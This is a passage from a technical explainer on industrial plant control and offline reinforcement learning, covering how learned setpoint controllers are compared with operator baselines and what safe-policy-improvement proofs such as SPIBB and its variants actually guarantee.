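# Replacing human operators in industrial control: learned controllers and the guarantee of doing no worse

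## How plants are controlled and what doing no worse than the operators means

Industrial control is the continuous adjustment of valves, pumps, fans, burners and compressors so that a plant delivers its product within safe limits. Operators once did all this by hand. During the twentieth century, automatic devices took over the fast, repetitive part, and people kept the slower decisions, such as how cold the cooling water should be or how many machines to run. Some owners of data centres, large buildings, heating networks, waterworks and chemical plants now let software that learns from data make some of these slower decisions.

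Owners usually ask that a new controller do no worse than the baseline, meaning the existing way of running the plant. The baseline also produces the records the controller learns from, and it takes over again when someone switches the controller off. Whether a controller meets the demand depends on which layer of the plant it controls, who or what the baseline is, and how performance is measured.

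### The layers of control in a cooling plant

A large building with central air conditioning has most of the layers. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe such a plant in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Chilled water runs through the building, picks up heat and returns warm. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves that heat into a second water loop, and an outdoor cooling tower releases it to the air by evaporation. Big plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly as spares.

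Control loops are the lowest level of plant control. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes three parts of a control loop: a sensor that measures something, a controller that compares the measurement with a target (the setpoint), and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, that changes the process. If the setpoint for water leaving the chiller is 7 °C and the sensor reads 8 °C, the loop makes the compressor work harder.

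Most such loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the command *u* from the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int e(t)\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term of a PID controller reacts to the present error, the integral term to the error that has built up over time, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) traces these terms to practical problems in the 1920s and 1930s. Early process plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical. Proportional controllers replaced them but settled slightly off target, so someone had to correct them by hand until the integral term made that correction automatic. A person still has to tune the three constants. According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes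 with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), a PID controller's performance depends heavily on this tuning, which is also the only way it handles limits such as a maximum reactor temperature, and it does so indirectly.

Single loops work poorly when one adjustment affects several measurements. In a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling, extra heat at the bottom changes the purity of both the top and bottom products. Model predictive control (MPC) handles this by using a mathematical model of the plant to calculate the lowest-cost series of moves over the coming minutes or hours that stays within the limits. It applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and recalculates. MPC was common in refineries and petrochemical plants by the end of the 1980s, but it spread more slowly elsewhere than people had expected. In Skogestad's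 experience, most other process industries still rely on combinations of PID loops and simple logic.

*Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) describes the textbook way to choose setpoints, in which an economic optimiser computes the best path for the process and passes it down to MPC and PID controllers. According to the lecture slides *Supervisory control*, such optimisers are rare in industry and manual control is still common, so the setpoints often come from an operator. In a chiller plant they usually come from a sequence of operations, a set of hand-written rules that specifies when to start a second chiller and what temperature each machine should hold. Luo and colleagues point out that good rules are hard to write because the best combination of settings changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment.

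Refineries and power stations use a distributed control system. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers around the site and collects their data, and operators watch and intervene through screens. Buildings use a building management system instead.

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, whatever the controller commands. This limits how bad an outcome can get, but the shutdown still costs the owner money. According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, where an international standard governs their design. Many are fully independent of the control system, though some modern ones exchange data with it.

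Learned controllers usually take over only the setpoint layer. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes one in a research factory whose heating network has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a controllable heat store. Its commands overwrite the written rules for switching these machines and setting their temperatures, while local controllers still run the pumps, valves and temperature loops. Luo and colleagues' controller also worked at this layer, issuing twelve commands every five minutes, including chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) lists some projects at the lowest layer, which tune PID controllers automatically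 or build the PID formula into a learned controller. Keeping the lower layers intact only partly reduces the risk, because a PID loop will accurately hold a bad setpoint.

### Learning from the plant's own records

A policy is a rule that maps what the sensors show to a control action. An operator's habits amount to a policy, and so does a sequence of operations. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy from experience, with a numerical reward as the measure of success. Luo and colleagues used 50 sensor readings as the input, the twelve settings as the action, and the plant's energy use over five minutes, with a minus sign, as the reward. The general aim is the highest expected total

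$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where π is the policy, *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number no larger than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The total matters because effects arrive late: filling a heat store burns gas now and saves it in the evening. To compare actions, many methods estimate a value *Q(s, a)*, the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy from then on.

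Reinforcement learning ordinarily improves these estimates by trying out different actions. On a running plant, a trial can spoil a batch or trip a machine, so offline reinforcement learning uses only records of past operation. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy, and in a plant it is often the baseline. Its exact form may be unknown. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) allows it to be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control.

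Plant records cover a narrow range of actions, and *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of test problems built around this fact. Experiments can harm the system, so working policies rarely include them, and the records contain nearly the same action every time a given situation comes up. The records can also be short. A city power network that records a decision every five minutes yields only about 52 week-long sequences a year.

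Suppose the operators of a chiller plant have only ever set the temperature of the water returning from the cooling tower between 24 and 27 °C. The plant drew 500 kW at 27 °C and 470 kW at 24 °C, because cooler water reduces the chiller's work. A model fitted to these records will estimate a saving of 10 kW per degree and predict 390 kW at 16 °C. The controller picks 16 °C because no other setting has a lower prediction. But on a humid day the tower cannot reach 16 °C, so the fans run at full speed and the plant draws 540 kW.

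The usual way of learning values then spreads the mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard target towards which a method called Q-learning adjusts each estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here *s′* is the next situation. The maximum covers all actions, including those that nobody took, so it tends to select an action whose value the model overestimates. That error then inflates the estimates for earlier steps. In the example, the plant's position at 10:00 looks good because the model wrongly predicts that 390 kW is achievable at 10:05. Trying the action once on the plant would expose the error, but nothing in the records contradicts it.

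Distribution shift is the gap between the situations and actions in the records and those the new controller produces. It tends to grow because an untried action can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where the next estimate is even less reliable.

Narrow records can also produce a model that ignores actions. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data, collected under a fixed set of rules, with many settings constant throughout. Their early models predicted well from the sensor readings alone and often ignored the actions, which made them useless for choosing actions. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault. The team found it by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected.

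According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), conservatism has been the dominant design principle in offline reinforcement learning. The methods imitate the recorded actions, keep the policy near them, or lower the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. A policy that stays close to the baseline has little room to improve on it. Qin and colleagues found that some offline algorithms could not match the policy that had produced their data.

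### Three baselines

"Matching the operators" can refer to quite different comparisons. Human operators choose setpoints by experience, and their choices vary from person to person and shift to shift. A fair comparison needs records of what they did and of the weather and load at the time. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) compared Google's cooling software with each site's historical performance before AI control. That baseline reflects the combined effect of past people, rules and equipment, so any other improvement since then could be credited to the software.

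Hand-written operating sequences are easier to test against because they are fixed and can run the plant on alternate days with the learned controller. But their quality varies widely. Before the trials that Luo and colleagues report, engineers tuned the existing sequence while preparing the buildings, which made it harder to beat than the rules in an average building.

Outperforming a human-tuned PID controller doesn't show that a learned controller can choose setpoints as well as an operator, because a PID loop only holds the setpoint it is given. For example, a learned controller might keep a reactor's temperature steadier than PID does but choose a worse temperature than the shift operator would. PID performance also depends so much on tuning that almost any controller looks good against a carelessly tuned loop.

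Research on offline learning often uses behaviour cloning, a model that learns to copy the recorded actions, as a stand-in for all of these. Qin and colleagues warn that when the records contain much random exploration, the copy is often worse than a real working policy, so an algorithm that outperforms the copy may still do worse than the rules already running the plant.

### Three meanings of "no worse"

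Average performance is the easiest test to pass. It requires only that *J*(new) ≥ *J*(baseline), so the new controller can perform badly on some days if it makes up for them on others.

A stricter owner also counts how often the plant breaks its limits, which are of two kinds. An action constraint restricts the command, for example a chiller setpoint no lower than 40 °F (about 4 °C). Software can check each command before sending it, so it can guarantee compliance. A state constraint restricts what the plant then does, for example a supply temperature that must stay below 45 °F (about 7 °C) for the next 15 minutes. Software can check this in advance only by predicting how the plant will behave. Luo and colleagues had 59 action constraints and 24 state constraints, and they guaranteed compliance only with the action constraints. The old rules also broke some of the state constraints occasionally,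 partly because the team had at first set those limits too tightly. Requiring no violations at all would therefore have been stricter than requiring the new controller to do no worse.

Bloor and colleagues distinguish limits that hold on average from limits that hold at every step. The standard framework for learning under constraints caps the expected total of violations, so individual violations can still occur. In their view, process plants typically need the limits to hold at every step, both during and after training.

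The strictest definition of doing no worse requires that, from every situation *s* onwards, the controller's expected total reward is at least as high as the baseline's. The controller must meet this standard separately in a heat wave, with a faulty sensor and during a restart after maintenance. No trial covers every situation, and formal guarantees depend on assumptions.

Invented numbers show how far these tests can diverge for one plant over one year.

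| Test | Baseline | Learned controller | No worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy over the year | 10,000 MWh | 9,000 MWh | Yes |
| Unplanned shutdowns over the year | 2 | 4 | No |
| Energy on each of the 35 hottest days | 50 MWh | 54 MWh | No |

The controller saves 10% of the energy but doubles the number of shutdowns, so it does better than the operators on average energy use and worse on broken limits. It also does worse in hot weather, using an extra 140 MWh over the 35 hot days, but the annual figure shows only the net saving of 1,000 MWh.

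Even when everything is combined into one cost figure, people can still disagree about how to price each part. At 100 euros per MWh, the saving is worth 100,000 euros. If a shutdown costs 20,000 euros, the controller still saves 60,000 euros after the two extra shutdowns, but at 80,000 euros per shutdown it loses 60,000. Lademann and colleagues note that many aims of plant operation, such as security of supply or limiting wear on the machines, have no direct price, so someone has to choose weights for them. A single year is also too short to judge shutdowns. If they occur independently at an average of two a year, an unchanged plant will still have four or more in about one year out of seven.

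Measurements on the research factory's heating network also favored different controllers on different measures. In three-day tests on the real equipment, Lademann and colleagues report operating costs of 8.6 cents per kWh for the learned controller and 8.3 for the written rules. The temperature fell short of its target by 3.5 K with the learned controller and 1.1 K with the rules. Carbon dioxide emissions were slightly lower with the learned controller, at 275.8 grams per kWh against 279.6, so the test would have counted as a success under a contract based only on emissions. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller had done better on both temperature and cost, at 7.2 cents per kWh against 8.8. The real tests were short and their starting conditions differed, but the simulation was clearly a poor guide to supply temperature on the real network.

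A non-regression guarantee is a theorem or contract clause stating that the new controller will do no worse than the baseline on a specified measure. A reader learns very little from it without knowing the measure and the baseline.

### Degrees of handover

In advisory mode, the system recommends actions and a human carries them out. Google began using such a system in its data centres in 2016. Gamble and Gao report that operators learned new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018, the software was sending commands directly to the cooling plant in several data centres.

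In closed-loop control, commands reach the plant without a human carrying out each one. The control is supervised as long as someone watches the plant and can step in. At Google, the local control system checked every command against its own limits, and operators could switch off AI control at any time. When they did, the site's existing rules took over as the fallback. A fallback is the controller or person that runs the plant when the learned controller is off.

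Plants differ in how a learned controller regains control after losing it. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues worked on, the software gained control only when an operator flipped a switch, and someone had to flip it again after a manual shut-off. The software lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce a valid action. In the research factory, the written rules took over when a storage tank's temperature left its permitted band, and the learned controller resumed automatically once the temperature returned to that band.

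Under unattended control nobody watches continuously, and an alarm or an automatic fallback has to bring a person in. Google's 2018 system was not unattended. A good record at one degree of handover is weak evidence for the next, because the earlier results depend partly on human oversight. In advisory mode an operator can discard a bad recommendation before it does harm. In supervised closed-loop control the results include whatever the supervisors and the fallback did, and moving to unattended control removes those supervisors. The factory figures above, for example, cover any periods when the written rules had stepped in.

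## Proofs that a learned policy will not do worse than the recorded one

It is hard to persuade the people responsible for a plant to switch to a learned policy that might perform much worse than their current one. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) gives this as the practical motive for safe policy improvement, the branch of offline reinforcement learning that seeks policies with a proof that they will, with high probability, be no worse than the baseline. All the evidence for the proof comes from records of past operation, so the proof can be made before the new policy controls anything.

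### The criterion

Most of these proofs treat the plant as a finite Markov decision process. This is a model with a finite list of states, a finite list of actions and, for each pair of state and action, fixed probabilities for the next state. Safe policy improvement then requires

$$P\big(J(\pi_{new}) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here *J* is the expected total reward, π<sub>b</sub> is the baseline, ζ is the loss the owner will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The probability reflects chance variation in the records. If δ is 0.05 and the plant produced 100 equally long sets of records, about 95 or more of them would lead to a policy within the tolerance.

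This is the average-performance test, the easiest of the three meanings of "no worse" to meet, and it lets the policy fall short by up to ζ. It covers broken limits only if the reward penalises them. The discount factor γ narrows the test further by giving later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.95 and a decision every five minutes, a reward five hours away counts for less than 5% of an immediate one, so a policy could empty a heat store in the morning and leave too little heat for the evening with almost no effect on *J*.

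Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, met the criterion in theory without any allowance. They looked for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across all plant models that fit the records. The baseline is itself a candidate, with an advantage of zero, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage cannot be negative. But the search is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large problems in reasonable time. Researchers have mostly used two more practical approaches.

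### Reweighting the recorded returns

Importance sampling estimates how the new policy would perform from the rewards that the old one earned. The analyst splits the records into sequences and gives each one a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{new}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A sequence gets a weight above 1 if the new policy would produce it more often than the baseline did. The average of weight times total reward estimates *J* for the new policy. The analyst then computes a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true value with probability at most δ, and recommends the new policy only if this bound is higher than the baseline's performance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published algorithms of this kind in 2015 under the name High Confidence Policy Improvement.

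The method needs no model of the plant and no finite list of states, as Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Its weakness is that it multiplies many ratios together. Suppose that operators pick one of two setpoints at random every five minutes, and that the new policy always picks the lower one. Over an hour, one recorded sequence in 4,096 matches the new policy and gets a weight of 4,096, while all the others get zero. Over two hours, the share falls to one in about 17 million. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

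The bound can be wrong when there are few sequences. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) note in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that the algorithms of Thomas and colleagues assume normally distributed estimates, which is false for so few sequences. Importance sampling is poorly suited to industrial plants because they run for months without a natural break.

### Copying the baseline where records are thin

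Laroche and colleagues proposed a different method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. The algorithm gives all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

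This example uses invented numbers for one state of the chiller plant, a humid afternoon at medium load, with three possible setpoints for the water returning from the cooling tower. The threshold is 100 records, and the energy figures are estimates for about the next hour and a half.

| Setpoint | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated energy | Ordinary offline learning | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
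| 27 °C | 600 | 60% | 830 kWh | 0% | 0% |
| 24 °C | 360 | 36% | 780 kWh | 0% | 96% |
| 20 °C | 40 | 4% | 700 kWh | 100% | 4% |

Ordinary offline learning always chooses 20 °C, based on only 40 records. SPIBB keeps choosing 20 °C 4% of the time, as the baseline does, and chooses 24 °C the other 96%, which lowers expected use by 30 kWh. If the estimate for 20 °C is badly wrong and the true figure is 900 kWh, ordinary learning uses 85 kWh more than the baseline. The SPIBB policy still saves 30 kWh, because it chooses 20 °C as often as the baseline and the error affects both equally.

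The algorithm applies this step in every state, recalculates all the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges and that the resulting policy meets the criterion for a ζ that depends on the threshold. They also tested a variant that may choose a thinly recorded action less often than the baseline did, but never more often. It did better in most of their tests, but the proof does not cover it.

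SPIBB can improve on the recorded policy only if the records contain different commands for the same state. A hand-written operating sequence always gives the same command in the same state, so every alternative has a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero. SPIBB then returns the sequence unchanged, which meets the guarantee of doing no worse but brings no improvement. Someone would have to vary the commands deliberately before SPIBB could improve a plant run on fixed rules.

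Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in simulation on a grid of 25 squares, generating 100,000 sets of records and looking at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large sets of records, because a few actions appeared only once or twice. SPIBB's worst cases did at least as well as the baseline in nearly all settings.

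### How many records the proofs require

Laroche and colleagues also state how much data would make copying unnecessary. Building on a theorem by Petrik and colleagues, they show that the best policy for the estimated model meets the criterion if every state-action pair has at least

$$N \ge \frac{8V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|X||A|2^{|X|}}{\delta}$$

records, where |X| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and *V* the largest possible total reward in absolute value.

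Suppose a small plant model has 50 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. If the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, *V* is 20. With ζ = 1, which is 5% of *V*, and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 8 × 400 / 0.0025, or 1.28 million, and the logarithm is that of 8,000 × 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 43.6. Multiplying the two gives about 56 million records for each state-action pair. A plant that makes a record every five minutes produces 105,120 a year, so it would have to stay in a single pair for about 530 years to collect that many, and collecting them for all 200 pairs would take at least 106,000 years.

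Smaller tolerances and longer horizons require even more records. Reducing ζ from 5% to 1% of *V* multiplies the requirement by 25. A γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 steps, or 100 minutes. Extending the horizon to a full day with the same 5% tolerance raises the requirement to about 12 billion records per pair.

SPIBB removes the requirement that every pair be well recorded, but its proof needs four times as many records for each pair it changes, about 223 million here, because it has to allow for error in the estimated values of both the new policy and the baseline. Nobody uses thresholds that high, and Laroche and colleagues set theirs between about 5 and 20 records. With a threshold of 10, the formula permits a loss of roughly 4,700 for the worked plant, where no two policies can differ by more than 40. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at this setting, and the case for the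 method rests on its test results.

The bound is loose because it has to hold even for the worst possible plant. Most of the logarithm comes from the term 2<sup>|X|</sup>, which guards against errors in every possible grouping of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by describing the same plant differently. When an action can lead to many states, it replaces the single draw among them with a chain of yes-or-no draws, first for whether the plant goes to state 1, then, if it doesn't, for whether it goes to state 2, and so on. The probability of ending up in each state is the same as before, but each draw has only two outcomes and is easier to estimate. The change is only in the proof, so the SPIBB algorithm runs exactly as before.

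The simpler form of this bound reduces the logarithm in the worked example from 43.6 to 15.7, and SPIBB's requirement from 223 million records to about 80 million. The reduction is greater for larger models. At 1,000 states, the old formula requires 3.6 billion records per pair and the new one about 110 million. Even the 80 million records in the worked example would take more than 760 years to collect at one every five minutes.

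Larger reductions in the data requirement come from giving the algorithm information about the plant. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, let an engineer mark state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities. If a fan has the same chance of failing to start in each of 40 states, the algorithm can pool the records from all 40. An optimal policy will never use an action whose best possible result earns less than another action's worst, so they also remove such actions before looking at any data. Together these steps reduced the data requirement by several orders of magnitude on simulated benchmarks. Simão reports similar reductions where each variable depends on only a few others, as a tank's level depends on its own valves but not on the temperature of a distant building.

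The proof then depends on the engineer's knowledge. For example, two fans of the same model but different ages may fail at different rates, and pooling their records would then give an estimate that looks precise but is wrong for both.

### Soft-SPIBB and its faulty proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt: with 99 records an action is frozen, and with 101 it can take over completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget ε for each state:

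$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi_{new}(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The error term *e(s, a)* shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so changes to well-recorded actions use little of the budget. In the chiller example, moving ten percentage points from 27 °C to 20 °C uses about twice as much of the budget as moving them from 27 °C to 24 °C. This method, Soft-SPIBB, found better policies than SPIBB in simulation, and its worst cases were better too. Nadjahi and colleagues described it as provably safe.

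In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), a group that included two Siemens researchers, showed that one such proof relies on a faulty assumption about how uncertainty spreads. The assumption requires the average error at the next step to be less than 1/γ times the error at the present one, or about 1.05 times for γ = 0.95. The group was interested in uses such as gas turbine control, where a company may have no simulator and cannot experiment on the machine.

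The assumption fails in a simple case. Suppose the records contain an action 100 times, and it led equally often to four different states. Each of those states then has only 25 records, so its error is twice as large. Scholl and colleagues proved that such a counterexample exists for every discount factor between 0 and 1, and that two next states are enough when the discount factor is above about 0.71. They also searched the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used for testing. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and records that satisfied the assumption throughout.

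Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring the new policy to also appear at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the total rewards that followed each action in the records. They proved that the loss then stays below ε*G*/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where *G* is the largest possible total reward. The proof requires the recorded totals for each state-action pair to be independent. In a continuously running plant, the totals that start at 10:00 and at 10:05 share almost all their rewards, so an analyst would have to discard most of the records to meet this requirement.

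The repaired method also has to give up performance for a meaningful guarantee. In the comparison tests on random problems, Scholl and colleagues tuned it for performance alone and arrived at ε = 2 and δ = 1, which means a confidence of zero. In separate tests with settings that made the guarantees meaningful, they found that the provably safe algorithms needed "huge amounts of data". Another of their variants, which has no proof, performed best in the SPIBB family.

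### When the operators' policy must be estimated

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it requires them as input. The control software provides them if the baseline is a written operating sequence, but human operators leave only a record of what they did. Simão and colleagues estimate the probabilities from such records by counting. If operators chose 24 °C in 36% of the recorded visits to a state, the estimated probability of that setting in that state is 36%.

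They proved that a guarantee survives this step in a weaker form. The chance of failure rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, and the tolerated loss grows by

$$\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|X||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

where *R* is the largest reward in one step and δ′ is the extra risk the analyst accepts. *N* now counts independent sequences of operation, where the earlier formulas counted single records. In the worked plant, with δ′ = 0.025 and each day as one sequence, a year of records adds about 37 to the tolerated loss, when the largest possible difference between two policies is 40. Bringing the addition down to 1 would take about 490,000 days. Here too the tests were much kinder than the theorem, and Simão and colleagues found little loss of performance compared with knowing the baseline exactly.

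Counting also merges operators who work differently. Suppose one operator always holds 24 °C and another always holds 27 °C, and they work equal numbers of shifts. The estimated baseline picks one of the two settings at random every five minutes. Neither operator ran the plant like that, and the constant switching could wear out equipment that both treated gently.

### A separate assurance about unsafe states

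None of these guarantees limits how often the plant enters a dangerous state, except through the reward. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) addresses part of this gap by extending Soft-SPIBB to problems with several objectives and separate safety constraints. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, May 2026) goes further by combining SPIBB with a shield, a filter that removes actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state.

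They build the shield from the same records. For every possible transition, they compute a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. They then calculate each action's worst-case chance of reaching an unsafe state before a chosen target state, assuming the safest available actions follow. The shield blocks the action if this chance exceeds a threshold θ. It also applies to the baseline, and any probability the baseline gave to blocked actions is divided equally among the permitted ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline.

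This example uses the earlier plant with 50 states and 4 actions, with four possible next states per action and 90% confidence in the whole set of ranges. An action that tripped the chiller once in 40 records has an observed risk of 2.5%, but the upper end of its range is about 37%. The shield blocks it when θ is 20%, the value used in three of the four benchmarks. An action with 10 trips in 600 records has an upper limit of about 11% and remains available. Few owners would accept a 20% chance of a trip, but showing that a single step carries a risk below 1% takes about 48,000 records of that action in that state without a trip. That is more than five months of five-minute data from one state-action pair, though still far less than the improvement bounds require.

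Galesloot and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times on simulated problems, none of which was an industrial process. The problems included a maze game with 118,000 states. Shielding improved both the average results and the worst 1% of results, most clearly when records were scarce. In the maze, even the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run.

The shield checks each decision separately and does not count risks already taken. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a trip each time it is taken, and safe actions are available afterwards. A shield with θ at 2% and ample records allows it, but a policy that takes it 100 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one trip. The method also assumes that engineers can list the unsafe states and the possible transitions, and that every state has at least one acceptable action.

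The shield also changes the improvement guarantee, which now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline rather than with the operators' recorded behavior. If the shield blocks an efficient setting that operators used safely but rarely, the shielded baseline may use more energy than the operators did, and a policy that improves on it may still do worse than them.

### Where the assumptions fail in a plant

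The proofs rely on a short list of states. Luo and colleagues' controller read 50 sensors, and even if each reading could take only two values, there would be about a million billion combinations. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes the classical methods as unsuitable for such problems because they depend on covering all states and actions. Its own theory covers larger problems, but it applies to a policy that keeps learning during operation, and offline learning is meant to avoid learning during operation. Other practical methods for large plants have no such proof.

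Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, states two further assumptions, that the probabilities do not change over time and that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real equipment fouls and wears, and sensors drift, so a plant would not stay the same for 530 years, and no chiller lasts that long. Using only recent records avoids mixing old and new behaviour, but leaves too few records. One year of five-minute data, spread evenly over the 200 pairs of the example plant, gives about 526 records each. The tighter bound on the loss is then about 390, still far above the possible maximum of 40.

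The baseline also has to be good, because the new policy copies it wherever there are few records. Records are often scarce for rare situations, such as a restart after a fault, where bad control does the most damage. Galesloot and colleagues call the safety of the fallback policy a critical assumption of SPIBB. Staying close to a poor baseline also limits improvement. When Laroche and colleagues started from a nearly random baseline, ordinary offline learning beat SPIBB on small sets of records, both on average and in the worst cases. SPIBB was most useful with a strong baseline, which is easy to make worse.

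More data would help with some of these problems, but it would not supply information that operators used and the sensors did not record. For example, a pump might rattle during 10% of its running hours while every sensor shows normal values. Operators slow the pump down when they hear the rattle and otherwise run it fast. The hourly costs, again invented, are as follows.

| | Share of hours | Cost at fast speed | Cost at slow speed | Operators' choice |
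|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet pump | 90% | €100 | €110 | Fast |
| Rattling pump | 10% | €500, including breakdowns | €130 | Slow |

The operators' average cost is €103 an hour. In the records, every fast hour cost €100 and every slow hour cost €130, all in what looks like the same state. The learned policy is therefore to always run fast, at a predicted cost of €100 an hour. On the real pump, this policy runs fast through the rattle and costs €140 an hour, 36% more than the operators' average.

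With 10,000 hours of records, both speeds appear far more often than any threshold used in practice requires, so SPIBB makes the same mistake, and longer records only make the estimates look more certain. Importance sampling also fails, because the operators heard nothing wrong in any of the fast hours it reweights. Falling back on the baseline doesn't help either, because a policy that copies the recorded frequencies runs the pump fast 90% of the time and slow 10% of the time at random, regardless of the noise. That policy matches every statistic in the records, but it costs about €137 an hour and does far worse than the operators.

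Delgrange and colleagues construct a similar failure in software. Their learned model treats two situations as one because the old policy received nearly the same reward in both. An action that increases the reward in the common situation causes a heavy loss in the rare one, so a policy that adopts it in both does worse than the old one. Better software could learn to tell those two situations apart, but at the pump the distinction is missing from the data. Simão lists such partial observability among the challenges that still need attention. Engineers can ask operators what they listen and look for, and a vibration sensor might pick up the rattle, but only records made after the sensor was installed would include it.

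## Offline learning tested on simulated plants

Most offline methods that can handle a large plant come without a proof that the learned policy will do no worse than the human operators. They keep the policy close to recorded practice in other ways, and most of the evidence for them comes from simulated plants.

### How the methods stay close to the records

A behaviour penalty marks the policy down for departing from what the operators did. In a simple version called TD3+BC, the policy π maximises

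$$\alpha\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2$$

averaged over the recorded situations *s* and actions *a*. A large α lets the policy pursue high value estimates, and a small α makes it copy the records. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, varied α on nine tasks in which a simulated robot learns to walk, run or hop. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert policy scores 100, the average was 66.6 for α up to 3, 41.9 between 3 and 20, and 19.3 between 20 and 80. The squared penalty also pulls the policy towards the average of the recorded actions. If one operator holds 24 °C and another 27 °C, it favours 25.5 °C, which neither of them used.

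Conservative Q-learning (CQL) makes the value estimates pessimistic. Bloor and colleagues give its objective for costs. Rewritten for rewards, the method minimises

$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')} - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim D}\,Q(s,a')\Big] + \big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2$$

where *D* is the set of records and *y* is the usual learning target. The bracket lowers the highest estimates and raises those of recorded actions. In the earlier chiller example, the model wrongly predicted 390 kW at 16 °C, against recorded figures of 470 kW at 24 °C and 500 kW at 27 °C. Suppose 40% of the records are at 24 °C and 60% at 27 °C, and count each value in hundreds of kW with a minus sign. The untried 16 °C then has 56% of the exponential weight and none of the records, so its estimate falls fastest, while the estimates for 24 °C and 27 °C rise. With α at zero, the false 390 kW stands. With a very large α, the estimates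 rank actions by how often operators chose them, regardless of how well they worked.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never asks for the value of an action that is missing from the records. It fits a value *V(s)* for each situation by minimising

$$\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

over recorded actions only. The indicator **1** equals 1 when *u* is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, *V* is the average over the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the best of them. With equal numbers of records at 24 °C and 27 °C, the fitted power draw is 485 kW at τ = 0.5 and 473 kW at τ = 0.9. The false 390 kW never enters the calculation.

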